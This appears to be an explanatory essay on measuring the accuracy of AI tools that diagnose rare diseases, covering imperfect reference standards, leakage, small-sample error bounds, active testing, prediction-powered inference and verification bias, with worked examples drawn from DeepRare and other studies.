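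Many patients can never get genetic confirmation of their diagnosis. Some rare diseases are not genetic, and *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that genomic testing produces a diagnosis less than half the time. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the histories of 113 patients, and only about a third had a genetic disease, so an evaluation that required a genetic finding would have excluded most of them.

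An expert panel can judge those patients. Several specialists read each patient's file and try to agree on a diagnosis, preferably without seeing the tool's answer, which could sway them. Their time is expensive, and if none of them has seen the disease before, they may all miss it. Evaluators often drop the patients on whom a panel cannot agree, and those patients are probably hard for the tool to diagnose too.

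A composite rule combines several findings in a way the evaluator fixes beforehand. For hypophosphatasia, which weakens the bones, the evaluator might count a patient as affected if they have either a harmful variant in the ALPL gene or low alkaline phosphatase together with typical bone changes. Accepting either result detects more affected patients than requiring both, but it correctly clears fewer unaffected ones. Suppose two tests each detect 90% of affected patients and correctly clear 95% of unaffected patients, with independent errors. Accepting one positive result detects 99% of affected patients but clears only about 90% of unaffected ones. Requiring both detects 81% and clears 99.75%.

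The easiest standard to obtain is the diagnosis already in the patient's record. Hospitals usually store diagnoses as ICD codes, but Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMIC-RD* that more than half of Orphanet's disease codes have no direct ICD equivalent. They searched the patients' notes instead. A language model found possible rare diseases in the notes of 223 out of 1,000 hospital patients, and four medical students checked each one. At least three students had to agree, which left 145 patients. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, they were checking whether the note recorded a genuine rare disease in that patient, so they would probably have confirmed a wrong diagnosis if the doctors had made one.

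| Reference standard | Typical errors | Cost and delay | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic finding | Misclassified variants, missed second diagnoses | High; weeks to years | Patients with non-genetic or unsolved disease |
| Expert panel | Blind spots that the members share | High; often weeks or months | Patients on whom the panel disagrees |
| Composite rule | Too many or too few cases, depending on strictness | Moderate; as slow as the slowest test | Patients who never had the tests |
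| Diagnosis in the record | Suspicions entered as facts, vague or missing codes | Low; no further delay | Patients whom nobody has diagnosed |

### When the reference is wrong

Consider a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has a particular disease. A tool answers it correctly 95% of the time and the reference standard 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

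0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The tool therefore scores 86%, although it is right more often than the reference used to score it. A second tool that copies the reference would score 100% and be right 90% of the time, so an evaluator who trusted the scores would choose the worse tool.

If the evaluator knows how often the reference is right, and its errors are independent of the tool's, the tool's true accuracy can be calculated. With 86% agreement and a reference that is right 90% of the time, it is (0.86 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 95%. But this correction overstates the tool's accuracy when the tool and the reference tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 90 of 100 patients, and 5 of the tool's 10 errors are also errors in the reference. The two agree on 90 patients, so the formula gives the tool an accuracy of 100%.

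Ranked lists of diseases are slightly different, because two wrong answers seldom name the same disease. The problem is otherwise the same, and it arises in practice. Zhao and colleagues had five experts write HPO terms for 367 patient records, then asked five physicians, who did not know which system had produced which list, to grade the terms DeepRare had extracted from the same records. The physicians judged 13% of DeepRare's lists incorrect, 67% correct and 19% better than the experts' own. Scoring DeepRare only on agreement with the experts would have penalised it for the lists judged better than theirs.

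### Estimating accuracy without a trusted answer

If no reference is reliable enough, a latent-class model can treat the true answer as hidden and estimate each judge's accuracy from how often several imperfect judges agree.

A simplified version needs only three judges and some arithmetic. Take the tool above, right 95% of the time, the 90% reference, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time. Assume that each is equally accurate on affected and unaffected patients. If their errors are independent, the tool agrees with the reference on 86% of patients and with the doctor on 77%, and the reference agrees with the doctor on 74%. The evaluator sees only those three agreement rates. Doubling each one and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The tool's accuracy then follows from

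0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

The square root of 0.81 is 0.9. Adding 1 and halving the result gives an accuracy of 95%, which is the correct figure. The evaluator has found it without knowing the answer for any patient.

A full latent-class model lets each judge have a different sensitivity and specificity. With three judges, the model has seven unknowns, including the share of patients who have the disease. Three yes/no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent facts, just enough to solve for the unknowns. With two judges, the model has five unknowns and the answers provide only three facts, so the evaluator has to assume some of the values.

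These accuracy estimates depend on conditional independence, meaning that among patients who have the disease, one judge's error must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold among patients who don't. The copying tool breaks this condition. When it is put back into the example, it agrees with the reference every time, and both agree with the doctor 74% of the time. The same arithmetic then attributes their shared mistakes to the doctor, the only independent judge. It estimates that the tool and the reference are 100% accurate, when both are really 90% accurate, and that the doctor is 74% accurate instead of 80%.

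Errors can be related without copying. A mild case with few recorded features is hard for everyone who reads the same notes, and two tools that use the HPO database will both be affected if its entry for a disease is wrong. With three judges, fitting the model uses all the information in the answers, leaving none to check the assumption that errors are unrelated. Adding judges helps only if they work from different evidence, such as an enzyme test, a genetic result and a specialist's examination. Even then, a rare disease will seldom have enough patients for precise estimates.

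### How the source of cases changes the score

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare with HPO terms from 40 published cases, a set called MME, and from 1,875 records in MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. The default version ranked the correct diagnosis first for 70% of the published cases but only 29% of the hospital records. The version coordinated by Google's Gemini 2 did so for 78% of the published cases, the highest share reported for DeepRare from HPO terms, but only 19% of the hospital records.

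The default version's results on all eight sets were as follows.

| Test set | Source | Cases | Diseases | HPO terms per case | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Published reports | 40 | 17 | 12.2 | 70% |
| LIRICAL | Published reports | 370 | 252 | 14.3 | 56% |
| DDD | Literature database | 2,283 | 2,150 | 18.0 | 43% |
| RAMEDIS | Uploaded by researchers | 624 | 74 | 10.1 | 73% |
| MyGene2 | Uploaded by patients and others | 146 | 58 | 7.9 | 73% |
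| HMS | German outpatient clinic | 88 | 39 | 19.4 | 57% |
| MIMIC-IV | US hospital | 1,875 | 355 | 10.1 | 29% |
| Xinhua | Chinese hospital | 975 | 314 | 4.0 | 58% |

DeepRare's headline average of 57% gives each of the seven public sets equal weight, so the 40 MME cases count as much as the 1,875 from MIMIC-IV. If every case counted equally, the average would be about 44%.

Hospital cases can be easier than published ones. DeepRare did better on cases from Xinhua Hospital, which had four terms per patient, than on the DDD set, which had eighteen. The Xinhua patients were attending for genetic diseases, so the rare disease probably explains most of what the doctor wrote down. A patient in MIMIC-IV may have come to hospital for something else, and the discharge summary can mix signs of the rare disease with complications of surgery. The MIMIC-IV labels are also weaker because GPT-4o decided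 from the diagnosis codes whether a patient had a rare disease, so some of DeepRare's apparent mistakes there may be errors in the labels.

The DDD set is also unusual because it comes from Gene2Phenotype, a database that links genes to diseases, and has hardly more cases than diseases. Many of its entries may therefore be closer to disease summaries than to patient records.

The rules for excluding patients also matter. At Xinhua, 14,098 patients had a rare-disease diagnosis, but Zhao and colleagues removed 8,278 of them (59%) because their records did not yield usable HPO terms. DeepRare would probably have done badly on most of those patients. The team also compared DeepRare with five experienced physicians, starting with 200 cases and dropping 37 that physicians considered too poorly documented to diagnose. On the remaining 163, DeepRare's first diagnosis was right in 64% of cases, compared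 with 55% for the physicians. The comparison is fair to both sides on those cases, but it does not apply to poorly documented patients.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues used a different method on the same Boston records and got an equally low score. It extracted about 128 features per patient, compared with 10 in Zhao and colleagues' version, and the best of five open language models ranked 20% of the recorded diseases first. That model, Llama 3.3, dates from 2024, so the score is weak evidence about current systems. Still, the result suggests that checking labels carefully is not enough to make hospital records easy test cases.

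An evaluator with a fixed budget must also choose between testing many diseases and testing many cases of each. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) used a hospital test set of 4,306 records covering 75 diseases, or about 57 per disease. That is enough to identify which of the 75 a model handles badly, but the test set doesn't measure how it handles the thousands of other diseases.

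If the tool is meant to flag patients who may have a rare disease, the test also needs patients without one. *RareLens* (2026) describes a collection of 157,525 cases, built partly to measure false alarms, of which 114,689 are not rare diseases. The proportion of patients with a rare disease also matters, because it affects what share of the flags are correct. Zhao and colleagues tested a screening add-on for DeepRare on a group in which one patient in five had a rare disease, and 84% of its flags were correct. In a clinic where 1 patient in 100 has one, about 17% of its flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

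Few teams test a tool on outside patients. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* (2026), a review of 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children, found that 76 reported internal validation, but only 21 validated their system on external data and 12 had a prospective component.

### A benchmark of 5,213 published cases

Running every tool on the same cases removes much of this variation. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Each case was a phenopacket, a standard file that lists a patient's features as HPO terms. The team turned the files into written prompts for seven language models, three of them specialised for medicine, and gave the same files to Exomiser without any genetic data. They matched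 the models' answers to Mondo, a standard catalogue of diseases, to avoid relying on human graders.

Reese and colleagues found that Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, and the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. The comparison was fair in that every system received the same features, but it suited Exomiser because the language models had no clinical notes to read. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and by late 2026 it was several generations old, so its result is a poor guide to what a current model would score.

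Chen and colleagues later ran RaDaR on the same 5,213 cases and reported that the right disease was in its top five 48.17% of the time (Recall@5). That figure isn't directly comparable with Exomiser's 35.5%, which counts only cases where the right disease ranked first (Recall@1). No general formula converts one measure into the other. On the MME cases, for example, the diagnosis tool PhenoBrain ranked the right disease first 25% of the time and in its top five 80% of the time.

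A valid comparison has to come from within one study. Chen and colleagues scored other language models and several phenotype-based tools by the same top-five measure, and RaDaR beat all of them on these cases. This is good evidence that by 2026 the older tools no longer outperformed language models, at least not one trained for the task. However, RaDaR learned from published case reports and the benchmark consists of published cases, so some patients may be in both.

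### Leakage

Leakage happens when a tool is trained or tested with information that it would not have about a new patient. A model trained on the published report of a test case may reproduce the diagnosis instead of working it out. Developers of large language models rarely disclose exactly what was in the training data, so the safest test cases are those still unpublished when training ended.

A tool can also find the answer during the test. Zhao and colleagues removed exact copies of the test patients from DeepRare's case bank, but very similar patients remained. On the MME set, GPT-4o alone got 1 of the 40 cases right with its first suggestion, and adding the case search raised this to 25. On the German outpatient cases, which had few close matches in the bank, the search made no difference to how many first suggestions were right. DeepRare's web search could also turn up the published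 report of the patient it is diagnosing.

Looking up similar patients is a legitimate way to make a diagnosis, and doctors do it too, but the score then depends on whether the next patient's disease is in the case bank. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases were absent from it. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 37% of them, compared with 58% of all the Xinhua patients. Part of the drop came from these diseases being harder to diagnose, because DeepSeek-V3 without any of DeepRare's tools also fell, from 42% to 26%. DeepRare still beat the plain model by 11 percentage points, so it was doing more than finding nearly identical cases.

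For MIMIC-IV and Xinhua, the team put older cases in the bank and kept recent ones for testing. This is a sensible precaution because a tool in real use can draw only on past cases.

Sometimes the answer is in the patient's notes. One of DeepRare's test patients had focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a kidney disease, and the first feature listed was "Focal segmental glomerulosclerosis". DeepRare treated it as one symptom among many and suggested five other diseases. Another tool might have repeated the term and received full marks. Searching for the disease's exact name would catch this example, but an evaluator also has to look for synonyms, gene names and drugs that doctors prescribe for only one condition.

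A less visible kind of leakage occurs when the tool and the test share a knowledge base. Exomiser compares patients with disease descriptions in the HPO database, and curators build many of those descriptions from published cases. If they used a report in the 5,213-case benchmark to describe its disease, Exomiser has an advantage on that case. The language models may have been trained on the same report, so it is hard to tell whether they or Exomiser benefit more. The overlap is easier to check for Exomiser, because the HPO database lists the publications behind its entries.

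### Where to cut off the record

A published case report usually ends with the diagnosis, so the evaluator has to decide how much of the report to show the tool. RareArena, a collection of tens of thousands of cases from open-access medical articles, uses its reports for two tasks. In the screening task, the text stops before the tests that confirmed the disease. The confirmation task includes the results of those tests but withholds the diagnosis.

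Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on 12,938 RareArena cases that they had kept out of its training. The right disease was among its first five suggestions in 42.5% of the screening cases and 70.3% of the confirmation cases. Both scores are useful, but the screening score is closer to what a doctor could expect when deciding which tests to order, while the confirmation score applies once the results are in and much of the difficult work is over. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a similar pattern in 21 language models, which did better with comprehensive information and struggled to produce a differential diagnosis when information was lacking.

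Even the screening task may be easier than a first appointment, because clinicians write case reports after they know the diagnosis and tend to select the details that turned out to matter.

### What counts as a match

A tool may answer with a synonym for the disease, a broader category or a neighbouring subtype, and evaluators have to decide whether to count that as correct. RareArena has a language model grade answers on three levels, with a broader category that contains the right disease falling between an exact answer and a miss. This keeps more information than a yes/no mark, but two evaluators can still report very different scores from the same grades if only one of them counts the middle level as correct.

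Human grading isn't fully reliable either. When two people scored a language model's answers to 80 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they agreed on only 66% of the scores. An evaluator who uses a language model to grade should therefore have people independently grade a sample, and compare how often the model agrees with them to how often they agree with each other.

Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a grader. They asked it where the right diagnosis appeared among DeepRare's five suggestions, but their instructions did not define a match, so whether a subtype or a parent disease counted depended on GPT-4o's judgment. Some of the accepted answers were also broad. For one patient with poor vision, the label listed five conditions linked to the gene OPA1, including a form of glaucoma, although the patient presumably did not have all five.

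The specialists' review of 200 DeepRare failures lets us estimate how much the rule matters. In 38.5% of those failures, DeepRare named a clinical mimic, a disease nearly identical to the correct one. In another 15.5%, it named a different disease with a related underlying cause.

Across all eight test sets, counting every case equally, DeepRare's default version had the right disease in its top five about 58% of the time. If the 200 failures are typical of the rest, the same answers would score roughly 74% with mimics accepted as correct, and about 81% with the related diseases accepted too.

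Whether to count a mimic as correct depends on what the doctor will do with the list. One failure involved a baby who died with very high levels of ammonia in the blood. The baby had carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency, but DeepRare's first suggestion was ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency. Both diseases stop the body from clearing ammonia, and the emergency treatment is much the same, so a doctor who followed the wrong diagnosis could still have taken the right first steps. A urine test can often tell the two apart, but DeepRare was not given its result. The difference matters to the parents because the baby's disease usually requires a faulty gene from both of them, while the one DeepRare suggested is carried on the X chromosome and mostly endangers sons. Counting a mimic as correct is reasonable for a tool that helps choose the next test, but a tool that informs genetic counselling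 has to name the exact disease.

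## Estimating error from a handful of confirmed cases

A score from 30 patients depends on both how good the tool is and which 30 patients the evaluator happened to get. Over thousands of cases the effect of chance mostly averages out, but with only two or three cases of a disease, chance can account for nearly the whole score.

### How wrong a tool with a perfect score could be

Suppose a tool diagnoses 30 out of 30 patients correctly. Its true error rate could be zero, but a tool that is wrong about 5% of patients would also get through 30 cases without a mistake about one time in five. To put a limit on the error rate, statisticians ask how high it could be before a result this good became a 1-in-20 fluke. If the error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of 30 right answers is (1 − p)³⁰. The limit is the value of p that solves

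(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which is about 9.5%. This is the exact binomial bound, in its one-sided 95% form. The more familiar method, which builds a margin of error from the observed error rate, is useless here because zero observed errors give a margin of zero.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. After n cases with no errors, the limit is about 3/n, or 10% for 30 cases. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For fewer than about ten cases, the limit it gives is much too high.

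| Cases, all correct | Exact limit on the error rate | Rule of three | Lowest accuracy the result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | – | 22% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 99% |

One error in 30 raises the limit to 14.9%, and two raise it to 19.5%. Each limit is the error rate p at which the chance of getting that many errors or fewer is 5%. Papers often report two-sided intervals, which allow 2.5% at each end. With no errors in 30 cases, the upper end of such an interval is 11.6%.

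Many rare diseases have too few published cases to bound the error rate much more tightly. Even an evaluator who obtained the files of all 60 published patients with Kyra's disease and found no errors could only put the error rate below 4.9%. A single error would raise that upper bound to 7.7%.

The calculation also requires independent cases. Thirty patients from ten families, where members of each family share a variant and have similar symptoms, may provide little more information than ten unrelated patients, for whom the limit is 26%.

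### The claim of 100% accuracy on 1,013 diseases

In the first preprint on DeepRare, from June 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported "100% accuracy for 1013 diseases". They had tested DeepRare on 6,401 cases covering 2,919 diseases, an average of about 2.2 cases per disease. If a disease has two cases and DeepRare gets both right, its true accuracy on that disease could be as low as 22%. With one case, it could be as low as 5%.

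Even those limits are too favourable, because they are valid only for a disease that the evaluator picks before seeing the results. These 1,013 diseases are on the list because DeepRare got all their cases right.

Luck could produce a list of roughly this length. One of the test sets, DDD, has 2,283 cases of 2,150 diseases, so at least 2,017 of those diseases have only one case in the set. DeepRare's first suggestion was right in 43% of DDD cases. If it had the same 43% chance on every case, whatever the disease, it would still score 100% on about 870 of the single-case diseases. Cases in the other test sets would remove some of these diseases from the list, and some diseases found only in those sets would be added. The claim is therefore weak evidence that DeepRare is reliable on any particular disease. A better test would be to try DeepRare on one new case of each of the 1,013 diseases.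 If the list were entirely luck, it would get fewer than half of them right.

The abstract of the version Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026 omits the claim. It instead describes "exceptional performance on 2,919 diseases" and reports the 57% average for Recall@1.

Comparisons between systems on the same cases are more trustworthy, because one lucky case can help any of them. Among diseases with ten cases or fewer, DeepSeek-V3 on its own exceeded 80% on 23.5% of diseases, while DeepRare did so on 31.8%. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points across so many diseases.

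### Averaging over patients or over diseases

Suppose a diagnostic tool is tested on 100 patients. Ninety have the same disease, and the tool gets 81 of them right. The other ten each have a different disease, and it gets two of them right. If every patient counts equally, the tool's accuracy is 83%. If every disease counts equally, it is 26%, the average of 90% for the common disease, 100% for two of the others, and 0% for the remaining eight.

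The average over patients predicts how often the tool will be right in a clinic with the same mix of diseases. The average over diseases is more useful to someone who needs a tool to handle whatever disease turns up, and it shows when a tool does well only on common diseases. It is also much less certain, because ten patients determine most of the result. In this example, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) is about 3 percentage points for the average over patients and 12 for the average over diseases. DeepRare's headline 57% is an average over test sets, so it differs from both.

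### Borrowing from similar diseases

An evaluator who wants a figure for one disease doesn't have to choose between its two cases and the average for all diseases. Partial pooling combines them. A simple version is

estimated accuracy = (right answers + m × group average) / (cases + m)

where the group is a set of similar diseases and m is the number of cases that the group average counts for. Take a group average of 60% and an m of 8. A disease with two right answers out of two gets an estimate of 68% instead of 100%, and one with none right out of two gets 48% instead of 0%. For a disease with 36 right out of 40, the estimate is 85%, close to its own score of 90%, because 40 cases outweigh the group.

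The evaluator can estimate m from how much the diseases in the group differ. If their scores vary no more than chance would produce, m should be large, and if they vary a lot, m should be small. This requires at least some diseases with two or more cases. If each disease has only one case, a tool that has a 60% chance of being right on every patient will look the same as a tool that is always right on 60% of diseases and always wrong on the rest. Most diseases in the DDD set have only one case, so the set contains very little information about m.

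The choice of group can affect the estimate more than the result of the confirmed case does. When Zhao and colleagues sorted their cases by medical specialty, DeepRare's first suggestion was right in 66% of kidney and urinary cases but only 31% of lung cases. Goodpasture disease damages both the kidneys and the lungs, so it could go in either group. If DeepRare got a single case of it right, partial pooling with an m of 8 would estimate its accuracy on the disease at 70% with the kidney group and 39% with the lung group. A better group might be diseases with equally detailed entries in the HPO database, since poor entries are a likely cause of errors.

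Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can be badly wrong about an unusual disease. If a tool always mistakes a disease for a more common mimic, and the test includes two cases of that disease, the formula still gives 48%. An evaluator should therefore report the number of cases next to every pooled estimate, and look at the actual mistakes before trusting the estimate.

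### When almost nobody has the disease

A screening tool can be right about 99% of people and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Take a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 people without the disease, which is 9,999 people. Its positive predictive value is

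90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

so about 1 flag in 112 is correct.

For half of the flags to be correct, the tool could raise only 90 false alarms instead of 9,999, which means a specificity of 99.991%. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would require testing about 33,000 people known not to have the disease, with no false alarms. A test on 300 unaffected people with no false alarms would not rule out a specificity as low as 99%, and therefore a positive predictive value below 1%.

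Hospitals face this problem when they screen everyone. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that searches a hospital's entire electronic record system for patients who may have a rare disease. A search for any rare disease has a much higher base rate than a search for one particular disease. Zhao and colleagues estimate that more than 300 million people, or roughly 4% of the world's population, have a rare disease. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 79% of flags would be correct. The real figure would be lower because the hospital is looking for undiagnosed patients, and many people with a rare disease already have a diagnosis.

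A second check on the flagged patients also helps. If another tool had the same sensitivity and specificity but made its mistakes independently, it would also flag 81 of the 90 affected people and about 100 of the 9,999 others, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. The gain will be smaller if both tools read the same notes, because they will share some of their mistakes.

### Choosing which cases to confirm

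Confirming a diagnosis is expensive, so an evaluator with 1,000 unconfirmed cases might afford only 100 confirmations. Choosing those 100 at random is safe, but it is inefficient if the tool's confidence already shows roughly where the errors are.

Suppose the tool is confident in 800 cases and wrong in 5% of them, and unsure in 200 and wrong in half of them. Its overall error rate is then 14%. With 100 cases chosen at random, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The evaluator can reduce it to 2.7 by confirming 64 confident cases and 36 unsure ones, which is as precise as about 160 random cases. This split, called Neyman allocation, samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by how much the results vary within it.

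The evaluator then has to correct for oversampling hard cases. If the tool was wrong in 3 of the 64 confident cases and 18 of the 36 unsure ones, the raw error rate is 21%. But each confident case represents 12.5 cases in the full set, and each unsure case about 5.6. Weighting the errors accordingly gives an estimate of 13.75%, close to the true 14%. *Active Testing* (Kossen et al., 2021) warns about the uncorrected estimate, because the cases a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average.

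The evaluator has to guess the error rates in advance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses an approximate version of the split for language models. Poor guesses make the estimate less precise, but the weighting keeps it unbiased as long as every case had some chance of selection. If the evaluator confirmed only uncertain cases, the estimated error rate would be about 50%, and weighting could not correct it.

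Kossen and colleagues' method goes further by using a second model to predict where errors are likely. For large language models, choosing cases this way can take a lot of computation. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) presents ways to choose them with less computation, along with a running estimate of how accurate the resulting error estimate is. That would help a hospital decide whether to pay for more confirmations. However, a chosen patient may still not get an answer, and if the hardest cases stay unconfirmed, the weights will no longer be right.

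### Letting a model mark the unconfirmed cases

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also makes use of cases that nobody has confirmed. A cheap judge, often a language model, marks the tool's diagnosis as right or wrong in every case. The evaluator uses the confirmed cases to find out how lenient or strict the judge is, and corrects for it:

estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on unconfirmed cases + (true accuracy − judge's pass rate) on confirmed cases

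For example, an AI judge passes a tool's answers in 80% of 1,000 unconfirmed cases. Among 50 confirmed cases, it passes 41 (82%), but the tool was right in only 36 (72%). The judge therefore overstates the tool's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 80% − 10% = 70%. The confirmed cases alone would have given 72%.

Using the judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge passed six wrong diagnoses and failed one correct one, the standard error falls from 6.3 points to 5.3. Reaching 5.3 without a judge would require about 73 confirmed cases.

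The evaluator can also give the judge's marks less weight. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many fewer confirmed cases the evaluator needs. With the best weight, the fraction saved is about equal to the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. In the example, the squared correlation is about 0.40, so the judge could save up to 40% of the confirmed cases.

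*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge's marks are right no more often than the tool's answers, no unbiased method using randomly chosen confirmed cases can cut the number needed by more than half. For example, if the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and the judge's marks are wrong in at least 10%, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are errors to find. Even a judge that usually agrees with the truth may save nothing. If it passed every answer from this tool, it would be right 90% of the time, but its marks would not help estimate the tool's error rate.

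Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on two language-model benchmarks, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a set of chatbot conversations. The savings were often well below half. When the judge gave right-or-wrong marks, the only exceptions were strong models judging a much weaker one. Savings rose somewhat when the judge gave a probability instead. These experiments used models from 2024, but the ceiling is a mathematical result, so it applies to newer models too.

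The theorem allows larger savings when the judge is more accurate than the tool. Rare-disease tools are often wrong, so many judges may meet that condition, but a judge still has to be very good to save much. If a tool is right in half of its cases, a judge whose marks are right 70% of the time, for good and bad diagnoses alike, would reduce the number of confirmed cases needed by only about 16%. To halve that number, the judge's marks would have to be right about 85% of the time.

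A judge could get closer to that if it had information the tool lacked. Genetic data greatly improved DeepRare's diagnoses, so a judge that read the patient's sequencing data would probably grade a symptoms-only tool more accurately than a judge that saw only the symptoms.

Prediction-powered inference is least dependable with very few confirmed cases. The evaluator usually has to estimate the best weight from the same cases that measure the tool's accuracy. Earlier work had promised that this tuned version always improves on the confirmed cases alone, but the proof applied only to large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens in small ones. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones must exceed

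1 / √(n − 2)

where n is the number of confirmed cases. With 20 cases, it must exceed about 0.24, and with six, 0.5. With three cases it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the judge can only make the estimate worse. Right-or-wrong marks are not normally distributed, and the exact threshold for them is different, but Mani and colleagues found the same pattern.

The method was also tested on a dataset of protein-structure predictions, where the correlation was 0.81. With 20 confirmed cases, the intervals from the simplest tuned version contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the confirmed cases alone. Most of this shortfall disappeared when half of the confirmed cases were used to set the weight and the other half to estimate accuracy, and then the halves were swapped and the two results averaged. But this raises the required correlation to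 about 0.35 with 20 cases.

All of these results assume that the confirmed cases are a random sample of the whole set, which is seldom true in rare disease.

### Answers that only rule something out

A specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the disease is outside their field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such answers, called complementary labels.

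One method requires a fixed list of K options, such as five medical specialties, with one expert for each. For every patient, the evaluator picks an expert at random and asks whether the disease belongs to that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the evaluator has the right answer. Otherwise, the evaluator rules out that specialty and checks whether the AI tool had chosen it.

Let A be the tool's accuracy and q the share of "no" cases in which it had chosen the option that the expert ruled out. When the tool is right, it can't have chosen that option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options. The expert was picked at random, so the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of those, and the chance that it is the tool's choice is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

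q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

Suppose there are five specialties and 200 "no" answers, and the tool had chosen the ruled-out specialty in 12 of those cases. Then q is 6%, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 76%, without anyone having had to identify the right specialty for any of the 200 patients.

The estimate is less precise than one from full answers, because multiplying q by K − 1 also multiplies its error. Yin and colleagues calculated that matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, or about five in this example. With few labels, the estimate can be negative.

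The method was tested on questions with known answers, and the experts' replies were generated from those answers, so no real specialists took part. On a set of medical exam questions, the full answers put the language model's accuracy at 92.66%. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 92.67% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points within each run, compared with 1.5 for 300 full answers. Combining the 300 full answers with 900 complementary labels reduced the standard deviation to 1.1 points. The method did much worse on a small set of financial reports with 16 industries to choose from. There, the complementary labels put the accuracy at 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, while the full answers in the same comparison gave 19%.

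Hospitals would have trouble meeting the requirement to pick the expert at random, because they send patients to the specialist who seems most relevant. Suppose the tool is right for 76% of patients and chooses neurology whenever it is wrong. If the evaluator used only patients whom a neurologist had seen and ruled out, q would be 24% and the estimated accuracy 4%. If the evaluator used only patients whom a cardiologist had seen and ruled out, q would be zero and the estimate 100%. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to send some files to specialists who had no clinical reason to see those patients, which is easy for a review of records but not for an examination.

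Specialties also overlap. Either a neurologist or a cardiologist could reasonably be the right choice for a patient with a muscle disease that weakens the heart, but the formula allows only one right option per patient. Yin and colleagues say the method would need extensions to handle overlapping fields and biased or uncertain answers.

Even if all this worked, it would measure only how often the tool names the right specialty, which is much easier than naming the disease. Treating each disease as an option would rarely be practical, because with 2,919 diseases and a tool that is right half the time, it would take more than 5,800 complementary labels to match one confirmed diagnosis.

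## Allowing for cases that are never confirmed

Even a few confirmed cases can give a fair estimate of a tool's accuracy if they were chosen at random. In hospitals, doctors usually choose which cases to confirm based on suspicion. They test the children a tool flags and mostly don't test the others, so they discover its false alarms but rarely the patients it missed. The resulting error is called verification bias, and it arises when a case's chance of being confirmed depends on the system's output or the doctor's suspicions.

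Suppose a hospital runs a flagging tool on 10,000 patients' records. The tool flags 200 patients, and the hospital tests them all. It also tests a random sample of 98 of the 9,800 unflagged patients.

| Group | Records | Tested | Confirmed | Estimated number with a rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 98 | 1 | 100 |

Among the tested patients, 61 have a rare disease and the tool flagged 60 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. But each of the 98 tested patients it didn't flag represents 100 unflagged patients. The one confirmed case among those 98 therefore suggests that the tool missed about 100 patients in all, which makes its sensitivity 60 out of 160, or 37.5%.

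Specificity, by contrast, is underestimated when only tested patients are counted. Of the 237 tested patients without a rare disease, the tool had left 97 unflagged, or 41%. In the full set of records, it left about 9,700 out of 9,840 unflagged, or 98.6%. The positive predictive value of 30% needs no correction, because the hospital tested every flagged patient.

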